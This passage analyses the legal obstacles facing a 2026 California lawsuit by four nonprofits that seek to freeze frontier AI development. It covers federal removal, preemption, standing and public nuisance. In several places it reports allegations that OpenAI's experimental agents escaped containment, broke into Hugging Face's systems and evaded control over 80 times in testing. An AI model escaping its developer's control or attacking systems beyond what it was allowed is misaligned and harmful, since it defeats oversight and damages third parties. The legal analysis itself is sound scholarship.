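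OpenAI made a weaker version of this argument in Florida. The state sued on 1 June 2026, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) described ten counts under state law, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The complaint also alleged conduct that would violate the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). OpenAI removed the case to federal court because of the references to COPPA, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied on 10 July that it made no claim under COPPA, and that the alleged violations were only one of several theories behind its state consumer claim. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reported that Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and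 "preposterous" and asked the judge to order OpenAI to pay the costs of the dispute.

The federal judge returned the case to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. The decision does not bind judges in California, but the two cases are similar on this question because both rely on a broad state consumer law and also allege public nuisance. On 28 September, within four months of suing, Florida made its most ambitious request, asking the state court in Highlands County to halt OpenAI's development, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026).

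### Complete and ordinary preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and it usually works as a defence. A company can argue in state court that federal law bars the nonprofits' claim, and a state judge who agrees must dismiss it. The argument does not move the case to federal court.

In a few fields, however, Congress has displaced state law so thoroughly that courts treat any claim in the field as federal, even if the plaintiff brings it under state law. This doctrine, called complete preemption, allows defendants to move the case to federal court. The Supreme Court has found complete preemption in only three statutes, which cover union contracts, employee benefit plans and the interest that national banks charge. The Ninth Circuit requires that Congress both intended to replace the state claim and provided a federal one. The second condition is a serious obstacle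 for AI companies, because no federal statute gives the public a claim against a developer for building a dangerous model.

Anthropic tried a related argument after Reddit accused it of taking users' posts to train its Claude models. Reddit sued on 4 June 2025 for breach of contract, unfair competition and other violations of state law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic filed its notice of removal on 3 July. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims, which only federal courts can hear. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic added in a later filing that Reddit did not own the copyright in its users' posts and had therefore disguised a "quintessential" copyright claim as a dispute over contracts and property.

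On 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson rejected Anthropic's argument that federal copyright law preempted Reddit's state claims. *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that she found each claim had an extra element that copyright law does not cover. For example, Reddit's user agreement restricted commercial scraping, and Reddit accused Anthropic of getting around technical safeguards. The ruling matters here because Thompson sits in the Northern District of California, where the nonprofits' case would go. Anthropic also had a stronger basis for its argument in that dispute than it would have now, because it could rely on a detailed federal copyright statute.

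### Federal policy on state AI rules

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI, mostly without passing laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

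The order does not block the nonprofits' lawsuit. A president cannot cancel state law by executive order without authority from Congress, and this order mainly directs federal agencies. It targets state laws about AI, whereas the UCL and nuisance law apply to every kind of business and are much older than the technology. The Justice Department could still send the judge a statement that a freeze would harm national interests. The judge would probably read it carefully but would not be bound by it.

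In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law that would stop states from regulating AI development, which the administration considers a national matter. States could still enforce general laws, such as fraud and consumer protection laws. This lawsuit would be hard to classify under the recommendations because the nonprofits are using a general law to stop AI development. Each side could find support in them, and the outcome would depend on the wording of any statute based on them.

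No such statute was in force by mid-November. Australasian Lawyer noted the lack of comprehensive federal regulation, and Claims Journal reported that the administration had avoided large-scale rules for fear of falling behind China. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes a law that only shields developers from the states less likely, though they could accept some preemption in exchange for federal safety rules. A law passed after the nonprofits sued could still apply to this case, because they want an order about future conduct and courts generally decide such requests under the law in force when they rule.

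Without a statute, the companies could argue that the Constitution bars one state from controlling an industry that operates across the country, or from interfering with the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs and defence. The first argument is harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A court order against development at companies based in California has a closer connection to the state than that law did. In any case, both arguments are defences, and a state judge can decide them.

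### Government contracts and federal officer removal

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1442, a federal officer sued in state court can move the case to federal court, and so can a private company that was "acting under" an officer. The company must show that the lawsuit relates to what it did for the government and that it has a plausible federal defence. It does not need the other defendants' consent. Preemption can serve as the federal defence, even though it could not justify removal by itself.

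The companies can draw some support for this argument from the AI contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Defense Department awarded in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). But selling to the government is not enough. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court explained that a private firm must be helping an officer carry out the government's own tasks, usually under the officer's guidance or control. A contract to build a military system to the department's specifications could meet that standard, but a subscription that gives civil servants the same chatbot as everyone else almost certainly could not.

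The Court's latest ruling on the statute, *Chevron USA v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026), made the next step easier. A Louisiana parish had sued over coastal damage from oil production dating back to the Second World War. Chevron's predecessor had a wartime contract to refine aviation fuel and had produced some of the crude oil itself. The lower court refused removal because the contract covered refining, not production. The Supreme Court read the words "relating to" broadly and ruled for Chevron. A company does not have to show that the government ordered the conduct the plaintiff is challenging, but a remote connection is not enough.

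An AI developer could compare training to producing crude oil and a military system to the finished fuel. If the Defense Department paid for a system built on the developer's next model, a lawsuit to stop that model's training would relate to the contract. This argument is the companies' most promising route to federal court. But they would train new models anyway, for hundreds of millions of ordinary customers, and could struggle to show that they do so under a federal officer's direction. The nonprofits could also weaken the argument by excluding government work from the order they want, but a developer could then keep training more capable models for the government.

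### What happened to the climate lawsuits

California has already seen a long dispute of this kind. In 2017, several of its cities and counties sued Chevron, BP and other oil companies in state court over the costs of climate change. They brought public nuisance and other state-law claims, accusing the companies of promoting fossil fuels while knowing the danger. The companies removed the cases to federal court on nearly every available ground. They argued that climate change was by nature a federal matter, that the claims raised substantial federal issues, that the Clean Air Act completely preempted the claims, and that the companies had worked under federal officers.

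Two judges in the same federal court disagreed in 2018 about whether climate cases belonged there. In March, Vince Chhabria sent San Mateo County's case and two others back to state court. A few weeks earlier, William Alsup had kept the cases brought by Oakland and San Francisco, reasoning that a worldwide problem needed a uniform federal rule. He dismissed them that June.

The Ninth Circuit reversed Alsup in *City of Oakland v. BP* (2020). The judges accepted that whether oil companies should pay for climate change was an important policy question, but found that the cities' claim did not depend on the meaning of any federal law. They also found that the Clean Air Act did not completely preempt the claim. If an AI company argued that a freeze on frontier models is too important for a state court, the argument might well persuade a state judge to refuse the freeze, but under *Oakland* it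 would not create federal jurisdiction.

In *County of San Mateo v. Chevron* (2022), the Ninth Circuit also rejected the federal officer argument. The companies pointed to fuel sales to the Navy, offshore drilling leases and an agreement to run an oil field that Chevron's predecessor shared with the Navy. The court considered these ordinary business dealings in which the government had not closely directed the companies. The *Plaquemines* ruling weakens any part of the *San Mateo* decision that required a tight link between the contract and the lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about who counts as acting under an officer is more likely to survive, and an AI company that sells standard products to federal agencies would have to overcome it.

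| Case | Main grounds for removal | Time from filing until the return to state court was settled |
|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI | References to COPPA | About 3 months |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Copyright law | Almost 10 months |
| San Mateo v. Chevron | Federal issues, preemption, federal officers | 5 years and 9 months |
| Oakland v. BP | Federal issues, preemption, federal officers | A little over 6 years |

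The difference is mostly due to appeals. A defendant normally cannot appeal when a federal judge sends a case back to state court, but Congress made an exception for federal officer removal. In *BP v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a company using this exception can ask the appeals court to review all its other grounds for removal. As a result, San Mateo's case had to go through the Ninth Circuit a second time, and Chhabria had put his order on hold during the appeal. An AI company therefore has a reason to mention its government contracts in a notice of removal even if it expects that argument to fail. The risk is modest. A judge can make the company pay the plaintiffs' legal costs if it had no objectively reasonable basis for removal, but after *Plaquemines* that would be hard to say of a developer with a substantial defence contract.

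The cities and counties won the argument over removal, but they may still lose on ordinary preemption. In *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021), another federal appeals court held that the city could not use state law to make oil companies pay for the effects of worldwide emissions. The city had sued in federal court from the start, so removal was not an issue. In 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to consider a similar question in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a Colorado case. A broad ruling for the oil companies would help AI developers argue that state nuisance law cannot govern a risk that crosses state and national borders. However, the oil companies can also rely on the Clean Air Act, and there is no equivalent statute for AI.

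If an AI company removed the nonprofits' case in December 2026 and the dispute lasted as long as San Mateo's, the case would return to San Francisco in the second half of 2032. This dispute should be shorter, because the Supreme Court has since settled some of the questions that caused the delay. But even a single appeal commonly takes a year or more, and any more capable models released in the meantime would add to the number a judge would have to order withdrawn.

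## Whether these groups are entitled to sue

In either court, the nonprofits must show that they have standing, the stake in a dispute that a plaintiff needs before a court will hear the claim. No report so far describes a challenge to their standing. The companies can still bring one, because under *Californians for Disability Rights v. Mervyn's* (2006), a defendant in California never loses the right to raise the issue, and a plaintiff must keep its standing until judgment.

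Before the nonprofits sued, lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could go to court to prevent an AI catastrophe. The nonprofits avoid part of this problem because the injury they blame on the companies is the staff time and money they have already spent responding to AI, not a future catastrophe.

### The rule since Proposition 64

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public, even if they had not been harmed. Some lawyers exploited this by suing many small businesses, such as car repair shops and nail salons, over minor violations and then offering to drop the cases for a payment. California voters responded in November 2004 by passing Proposition 64. Section 17204 of the Business and Professions Code now allows a private plaintiff to sue only after suffering an "injury in fact" and losing "money or property as a result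 of the unfair competition". Public prosecutors do not have to meet this requirement.

The *Mervyn's* case shows how much the rule changed for advocacy groups. A disability rights organisation that claimed no loss of its own had sued a department store chain because the aisles were too narrow for wheelchairs. Proposition 64 passed while the case was on appeal, and the California Supreme Court held that the new rule applied to the case.

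The same court explained what counts as a loss in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011). James Benson had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The court held that a buyer who would not have bought a product without the false label has lost the money he spent on it. It rejected the company's argument that Benson had lost nothing because he had paid for locks and received them. Under the court's two-part test, the plaintiff must have suffered an economic injury, even a trivial one, and the unfair practice must have caused it.

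Benson's theory does not fit the nonprofits, because they are not suing over something they bought. They also cannot rely on their supporters' losses, so each nonprofit needs a loss of its own. In *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a union could not bring a UCL claim based only on injuries to its members.

According to ABC News, the four groups claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the acute harms threatened by each company's models. EconoTimes reports that one of them, Irreplaceable Education Fund, shifted resources from other work to AI risks. Neither article gives the hours or money diverted, or an example of a project that a group dropped. The groups can probably survive a demurrer without such details, but they would need evidence by summary judgment.

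### How a doctors' association met the test

The claim about diverted resources closely follows *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the nonprofits' most important precedent on standing. Aetna, a health insurer, had adopted a policy to discourage doctors in its network from referring patients outside it, and doctors who continued could be removed. The association, which represents California doctors, had its staff investigate the policy, advise members, prepare guidance and raise the matter with Aetna and state regulators. The association estimated that this work took 200 to 250 hours.

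The association sued under the UCL, and two lower courts ruled that it lacked standing. The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that an organisation loses money or property when it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its mission. Staff time counts even if the employees would have received the same salaries anyway, because the organisation paid for that time and could not use it for other work.

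The court set limits on this rule. The mission must be genuine and must predate the dispute, so nobody can create an organisation in order to sue. The organisation also cannot count spending on UCL litigation or preparation for it. Otherwise any group could acquire standing by hiring a lawyer, and Proposition 64 would have no effect. The court found only that the association had enough evidence to go to trial on the issue, and Aetna could still dispute the hours and the reasons for them.

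To use this precedent, a nonprofit would have to establish four things about itself:

1. It had a genuine mission before the dispute began.
2. The practices it is challenging threaten that mission.
3. It responded with money or staff time that it would otherwise have used for something else, apart from any work on the lawsuit.
4. It did so because of the practices of the particular company it is suing.

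### Mission and threat

Public Citizen can easily show a genuine mission. Its website, which announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), lists eight areas of work, including consumer and worker safeguards, drug safety, health care and climate. AI is not a separate area, but articles about it appear under consumer safeguards and climate. A judge would probably accept that uncontrollable AI threatens the group's mission, because protecting consumers from unsafe products is close enough to the subject of this lawsuit.

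The connection is less direct for Heat Initiative. AI companies' products can affect the children it campaigns to protect, but none of the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful is specifically about children. If its staff spent the summer of 2026 dealing with chatbots that gave teenagers dangerous advice, the companies could say that this time was unrelated to the practices in the complaint.

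Heat Initiative could answer that a company unable to control its models cannot make them safe for children, which is a reasonable argument if the group can point to work on that problem. A weaker argument would be that human extinction would harm children. Extinction would end the mission of every organization in California, and a judge is unlikely to accept a theory that gives all of them standing. In the *Aetna* case, by contrast, the insurer aimed its policy at the doctors the association represented.

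By contrast, the Alliance for Secure AI benefits from a mission that matches the complaint almost exactly, but that match makes it harder for the group to show that it diverted any resources.

Irreplaceable's position depends on facts that it has yet to prove. "Education fund" in an American nonprofit's name usually refers to informing the public about an issue rather than running schools. If Irreplaceable cut back an established programme of other work to deal with AI, as it reportedly claims, it may fit the precedent better than the other three. The companies would want to know when it made the change, and whether it was already planning to sue.

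### Whether opposing AI can divert a group from opposing AI

An organisation that exists to warn people about AI has not obviously lost anything by doing that work. Suppose it planned to spend $1 million on warnings in 2026 and did so. The July escape of OpenAI's agents may have given its staff more to discuss, but the group still spent the money on what donors gave it for. The companies could argue that calling this a diversion of resources would give standing to every group that campaigns against a business, which is close to what voters tried to end in 2004.

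The nonprofits could answer with the *Aetna* case itself. The medical association had standing because its staff had to set aside other projects to deal with Aetna's policy, even though representing doctors in disputes with insurers was a normal part of its work. By the same reasoning, if an employee at the Alliance had planned to spend August on a guide to AI in the workplace and instead spent it explaining the Hugging Face break-in to state officials, the Alliance lost the guide, and that loss would count even though both projects concerned AI.

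*Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), an earlier decision by a California appeal court, supports this answer. An animal welfare group sued a restaurant for serving foie gras despite a state ban. The group had long opposed foie gras, so the dispute was within its ordinary work. The court still allowed the lawsuit to continue because the group had evidence that it had diverted resources from other activities to investigate the restaurant and press the local authorities to act.

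The answer works only if the group can identify what it gave up. In the $1 million budget example, a cancelled report or a postponed campaign would be good evidence, especially if an email from before July mentioned the original plan. A statement that AI had become a higher priority would be much weaker. An organisation founded specifically to stop these companies from building frontier AI might have no other plans to point to. It would then have trouble even if its staff had spent months working only on the companies' conduct.

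Public Citizen has a mixed record on this point. In the eleven weeks to 10 November 2025, it published at least a dozen press releases, letters and other documents about AI. It opposed plans to give OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the company's for-profit business, drafted a model state law on AI in health insurance decisions, and joined a coalition asking the federal government to block the use of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company. In October and November, it repeated its request about Grok and demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, an AI video tool.

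The companies could use these publications to show that Public Citizen routinely criticised AI developers long before the incidents of 2026. Much of this work also concerned company structure, health insurance and fake videos, so it would not count as a response to models that escape or hack. But Public Citizen could use the same record as a baseline. If its staff stopped working on health insurance or AI video to respond to the July escape, it could show the change in plans that the *Aetna* ruling requires.

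Either argument would make the groups' internal records important. In discovery, the companies could ask for timesheets, budgets, work plans and board minutes. They would look closely at the weeks before 12 November, when any of the groups may have been preparing the lawsuit. An hour spent studying the Hugging Face break-in counts if it was to brief legislators, but not if it was to draft the complaint. Small organisations rarely keep records that make this distinction, and Public Citizen may find it especially hard to make because it lists litigation among its areas of work.

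### A loss from each company

Section 17204 requires a loss that resulted from the unfair competition, so a group that spent money because of OpenAI's conduct cannot use that expense to sue Meta. For each of the five developers, at least one of the four nonprofits must have a valid loss caused by that developer's conduct. A single group with good records could meet this requirement for all five.

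ABC News' account suggests that the nonprofits' lawyers have planned for this, since the groups claim to have responded to harms threatened by "each of the companies' advancing AI models". The claim is most plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic, because a group could have dropped other work to deal with the specific incidents involving their systems.

The nonprofits have no such incident to cite against Google, Meta or SpaceXSI, so they may have to rely on general work, such as a report on the dangers of the whole industry. Meta could then argue that the nonprofit that wrote it would have written the same report even if Meta had never built an AI model, because the other four developers would have given it enough reason. Google and SpaceXSI could make the same argument. If a judge accepted it from every company, none of them would be responsible for the cost of the report, even though the nonprofit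 wrote it only because of what the five were doing together.

California courts avoid that result in injury cases by asking whether each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. A judge who did the same here could find that all five companies caused the group to write the report. But *Aetna* involved one insurer and one policy, so the California Supreme Court did not have to decide how its rule applies when a group responds to an industry.

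If the nonprofits can document even a few days of work on a Google model or a Meta safety policy, that might be enough to give them standing to sue that company, since *Kwikset* requires only a small loss. The work would have to concern one of the practices in the complaint, and the nonprofits would be safest relying on work they did before they sued.

### The stricter federal test

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The associations said they had diverted time and money from other work to study the drug, petition the agency and inform the public. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not give them standing. It wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information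 and campaigning against a defendant's actions.

The Court treated the case differently from *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which had favoured organisations. In *Havens*, a fair housing group that ran a counselling service for people looking for homes accused a property company of falsely telling Black people that no flats were available. Those lies directly interfered with the counselling service, whereas the medical associations had chosen to campaign against a decision they disliked.

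The four nonprofits look more like the medical associations. They would have a better federal claim if an AI agent had broken into their computers or disrupted a service they provide, but there are no reports of either. A federal judge would therefore probably find that they lack standing, even if a state judge would let them continue.

A company that moved the case to federal court would gain little by challenging the nonprofits' standing there. It would have the burden of showing that the federal court has jurisdiction, including that the plaintiffs have standing. Arguing that they had suffered no injury would therefore undermine its own basis for being in that court. If the argument succeeded, 28 U.S.C. § 1447(c) would require the court to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016).

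The nonprofits could themselves argue that they lack federal standing, as plaintiffs sometimes do when they want to return to state court. To keep the case in federal court, the defendant then has to argue that it injured them. State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rule, so a plaintiff who fails it can still have a valid case in San Francisco.

This tactic carries some risk under the UCL. In Proposition 64, voters declared that they wanted to stop private lawyers from suing without a client who had been injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". The companies could argue that California adopted the federal definition of injury, and that the US Supreme Court narrowed that definition a year after the *Aetna* decision. On that reading, if campaigning costs are not an injury in federal court, they are not one under the UCL either. If the nonprofits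 stated that they lack federal standing, they would help the companies make this argument.

The nonprofits have two good answers. First, the Ninth Circuit already accepted diverted resources as an injury when voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, and those voters did not necessarily agree to every later change in federal law. Second, and more importantly, the California Supreme Court has final authority over what a California statute means, so a trial judge in San Francisco must follow its *Aetna* ruling until that court changes it. The companies' argument should therefore fail in the trial court, but they could preserve it for appeal, where it may become their most serious challenge to the nonprofits' standing.

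### An order to protect everyone

The nonprofits may have lost no more than a few hundred hours of work, but they want an order that would restrict five of the world's leading AI developers and is plainly meant to protect many people besides the plaintiffs.

California law allows a private plaintiff who shows a personal loss to seek a public injunction, an order whose main purpose and effect is to stop unlawful acts that threaten future injury to the general public. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), Sharon McGill sued over the marketing of an insurance-like plan attached to her credit card. Her agreement with the bank required arbitration and prohibited her from seeking a public injunction. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce that prohibition and explained that Proposition 64 had not abolished such injunctions.

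The companies could cite *Arias v. Superior Court* (2009) in response. Jose Arias, a dairy worker, sued his employer on behalf of himself and his fellow workers over unpaid wages and other labour violations. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who brings UCL claims on behalf of other people must meet the requirements for a class action. These include showing that an identifiable group has enough in common for one plaintiff to represent them. The nonprofits have not tried to meet these requirements.

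But Citibank made essentially the same argument against McGill and lost. The court explained that someone who asks for a public injunction is not pursuing other people's individual claims, even though other people benefit. The nonprofits would need a class action to seek refunds for everyone who pays for ChatGPT, but they want only an order about the companies' future conduct, so *Arias* should not bar their suit.

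The companies might also object that a freeze would hurt many members of the public, including businesses and patients who could benefit from better models. That objection matters to whether a judge should grant the order, but it does not take away a plaintiff's right to ask for it. The *McGill* definition covers only unlawful acts, so a plaintiff with standing would still lose if California law permits what the companies are doing.

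If a judge found that none of the four groups had standing, the lawsuit would not necessarily end. In *Branick v. Downey Savings* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that Proposition 64 does not prevent plaintiffs from asking to amend a complaint to add someone who meets its standing requirements. A business that paid to repair its systems after an AI agent broke in would have a much clearer loss than an advocacy group. Hugging Face is one candidate, though a company that hosts AI models may not want a court to freeze AI development. Its loss would support a claim only against OpenAI, so the nonprofits would still need someone with a loss caused by each of the other four developers.

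## Whether frontier AI development can be an unlawful business practice

The companies can argue early in the case that they are doing nothing unlawful, by filing a demurrer or, in federal court, a motion to dismiss. No public report describes them filing either.

A second lawsuit may produce a ruling on similar questions. On 16 November 2026, four days after the nonprofits filed, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta also relies on the UCL and public nuisance, but he is not asking for a freeze. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 23 November 2026), the latest report on that suit, mentions no demurrer or ruling.

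### What a judge would assume to be true

On a demurrer, a judge accepts the facts in the complaint but not the plaintiffs' legal conclusions, a rule the California Supreme Court restated in *Blank v. Kirwan* (1985). The judge would not have to accept, for example, that the break-in at Hugging Face was a public nuisance.

Some important allegations fall between fact and opinion. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that there is "no reliable method to control" the companies' AI systems. Experts could testify for and against this at trial, so a judge would probably accept it at the demurrer stage. This stage is relatively favourable to the nonprofits because the companies would have to wait to present their best evidence about safeguards. A judge is less likely to accept a prediction that AI will kill everyone, since courts do not have to treat speculation as fact.

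A demurrer must also defeat a whole claim. If the nonprofits put all five practices into a single UCL claim, one valid theory would be enough to defeat the demurrer. Under *PH II v. Superior Court* (1995), however, defendants can move to strike the legally invalid parts of a claim. The companies may well file both a demurrer and a motion to strike the allegations about AGI and self-improvement. If the judge rules against the nonprofits, they would normally be allowed to amend the complaint, as long as there is a reasonable possibility that they can fix it.

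### How the UCL borrows other laws

The UCL has no list of unlawful practices, so a plaintiff "borrows" a violation of almost any other law and treats it as unfair competition. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the plaintiff accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to children. The criminal statute against such sales gave private plaintiffs no right to sue, but the California Supreme Court allowed the UCL claim. Voters have since tightened the rules on who may sue, but plaintiffs can still borrow laws in this way.

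The nonprofits therefore need a law that each practice breaks. According to Hetzscholdt, their 63-page complaint relies on the UCL's bans on both "unlawful" and "unfair" practices. Press accounts identify public nuisance as the law behind the "unlawful" claim. It has an advantage over other injury claims because California defines it by statute and makes it a misdemeanour, and some courts refuse to base an "unlawful" claim on judge-made law alone.

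### The five practices

The hacking allegation has the clearest legal basis because breaking into computers is already a crime, but intent is difficult to prove. Section 502 of California's Penal Code covers a person who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed, and the federal hacking statute requires intentional access. OpenAI started the agents, but it had tried to confine them.

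The allegations in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* provide the best available answer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, although it puts them on its public products. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Which of the two it did could decide the issue, because ignoring the signs and keeping the agents running comes close to acting knowingly, while missing them is only careless.

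The wording of the nonprofits' allegation may also be a problem. Bot Mutiny describes them as objecting to "deploying" systems that hack, but the July agents ran on experimental models in OpenAI's research environment, and developers usually use "deploy" to mean releasing a product. The nonprofits could solve this by amending the complaint to cover testing.

No statute makes it illegal for an AI system to escape its developer's control. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report certain losses of control to the state, including those that cause death or bodily injury, but this duty does not ban the activity that led to them. The escape allegation therefore depends on what the escaped system did, which would have to be unlawful as hacking or as a nuisance.

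The allegation about deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks depends almost entirely on nuisance law, and the allegations about AGI and recursive self-improvement have an even weaker basis. No California or federal law prohibits a company from trying to build superintelligence or from using AI to do research. The UCL lets a judge stop a practice that a company only "proposes" to engage in, so the nonprofits do not have to wait until AGI exists. But the proposed conduct must itself be unlawful, as a planned fraud would be.

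Even Bonta objects only to the way OpenAI conducts its research, and does not treat self-improvement as a wrong in itself. He mentions self-improvement as one reason safeguards are essential, and describes AI's potential for science and the economy.

### What makes a nuisance public

Under section 3479 of California's Civil Code, a nuisance is anything that is harmful to health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property in a way that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects an entire community or neighbourhood, or "any considerable number of persons", at the same time, even if some people are harmed more than others.

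The leading modern case on public nuisance is *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997). San Jose had asked for an order against gang members who dealt drugs and intimidated residents in the Rocksprings neighbourhood, and the California Supreme Court upheld the disputed parts of the order. The court said that an interference with a public right must be both substantial and unreasonable. It is substantial if it causes significant harm by an objective standard, and unreasonable if that harm outweighs the social usefulness of the activity. The court added that judges may not extend public nuisance beyond the legislature's definition. The companies can cite this limit against a theory that covers an entire field of research.

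The nonprofits must first identify a public right. Their allegations concern public health and the use of property, including computer systems. Public health is a classic public right. Computer security is less certain, because the right to keep intruders out of Hugging Face's systems belongs to the company, not the public. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, polluting a stream is not a public nuisance merely because it stops landowners along the stream from using the water, even if there are a hundred of them. It is a public nuisance if the pollution closes a public beach.

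The nonprofits could argue that agents able to attack almost any connected system threaten something everyone shares. Bonta similarly argues that any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet could be at risk. The broad wording of section 3480 helps both arguments.

It is open to dispute whether the harm so far is substantial. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said that the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or service availability, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but that its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. This was a serious security failure for one company, but by itself it falls well short of harm to a community.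 The other incidents, especially the one involving an Australian health database, strengthen the claim, as does Bonta's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Weighing harm against usefulness is hard on a demurrer because it depends on evidence. The result would also vary by practice. Developing better models in general has great value, while testing hacking agents in an insecure environment has little value that a secure one would not provide.

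### Lead paint and guns

The nonprofits' most helpful precedent on causation is probably *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint because decades-old paint was still poisoning children. A state appeal court held three companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that it would harm children. The court found that the promotion was a substantial factor in the harm, even though builders, painters and landlords had made decisions in between. It limited liability to homes built before 1951, for lack of evidence that the companies' promotion had led to the use of lead paint in later homes.

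This knowledge requirement is part of the reason the executives' warnings matter so much in the nonprofits' case. But the paint makers knew about a poison that doctors had already documented, while Amodei's 25 per cent estimate is a forecast. The AI companies have also publicized the danger, whereas the paint makers advertised their product as suitable for homes. That difference makes the comparison less exact, although warning the public does not excuse a nuisance.

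In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), cities and counties alleged that gun makers' and distributors' sales practices let weapons reach criminals. Like the nonprofits, they sued under both the UCL and public nuisance law. The appeal court found that knowing some guns would end up with criminals was not enough to make the companies liable. It ruled for the companies because the plaintiffs had no evidence connecting any particular practice to the illegal acquisition of guns or to the crimes that followed.

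The gun case is a serious obstacle to claims about misuse. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a bioweapon, a developer could point to the terrorist's decision and demand proof that its own practices made the difference. The case is less of an obstacle to claims about the July incident, because agents run by OpenAI itself carried out the attack on Hugging Face, with no criminal in between.

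The gun makers won at summary judgment, after the plaintiffs had been able to gather evidence. A judge might therefore let the nonprofits past a demurrer and later rule against them for lack of proof. Google, Meta and SpaceXSI would have the best chance of such a ruling, since the opening pages of the complaint tie none of the incidents to them.

### Harm that has not happened yet

The nonprofits also argue that the companies' work could eventually lead to a permanent loss of human control, as Dino (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies, seek halt to new AI model*. California law gives limited help to people who sue over harm they fear will happen. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners near an airport objected to jet fuel tanks that they thought might explode. The appeals court held that fear of a future injury, without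 any present interference with their property, did not support a claim for private nuisance.

The lead paint case is more favourable. The companies had to pay into a fund for inspecting homes and removing lead hazards, including in homes where no child had yet fallen ill. But the paint was already on the walls and its effects on children were well known, whereas a model that nobody has built is a much more speculative hazard. An older comparison is *Heeg v. Licht* (1880), a case about stored gunpowder, although that powder had already exploded. New York's highest court held that a jury could treat a powder store as a nuisance because of its location and the amount of powder, even if the owner had not been careless.

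None of these cases establishes how a judge should weigh a small chance of enormous harm. Suppose the judge believed a new model had one chance in 1,000 of causing 10 million deaths. That is an average of 10,000 deaths, which would outweigh the benefits of most business activities. The judge might still find no interference with a public right, since there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that the model did not cause those deaths. Nuisance law developed around smoke, sewage and noise, which people can observe before they sue.

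The past incidents may help the nonprofits, which can present them as the early stage of a harm already under way, so that a court would not have to rely on forecasts alone. This argument works well for cyberattacks by autonomous agents but poorly for extinction, because none of the reported incidents killed anyone.

### Private plaintiffs and public nuisances

Section 3493 of the Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. The injury must differ in kind from what everyone else suffers. The owners in the *Koll-Irvine* case failed this test too, because their neighbours faced the same danger of an explosion.

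The nonprofits could argue that diverting their staff from other projects is a special injury, since most people threatened by AI have no staff to divert. The argument is plausible but untested. If courts widely accepted it, section 3493 would prevent very few groups that campaign against a nuisance from suing over it.

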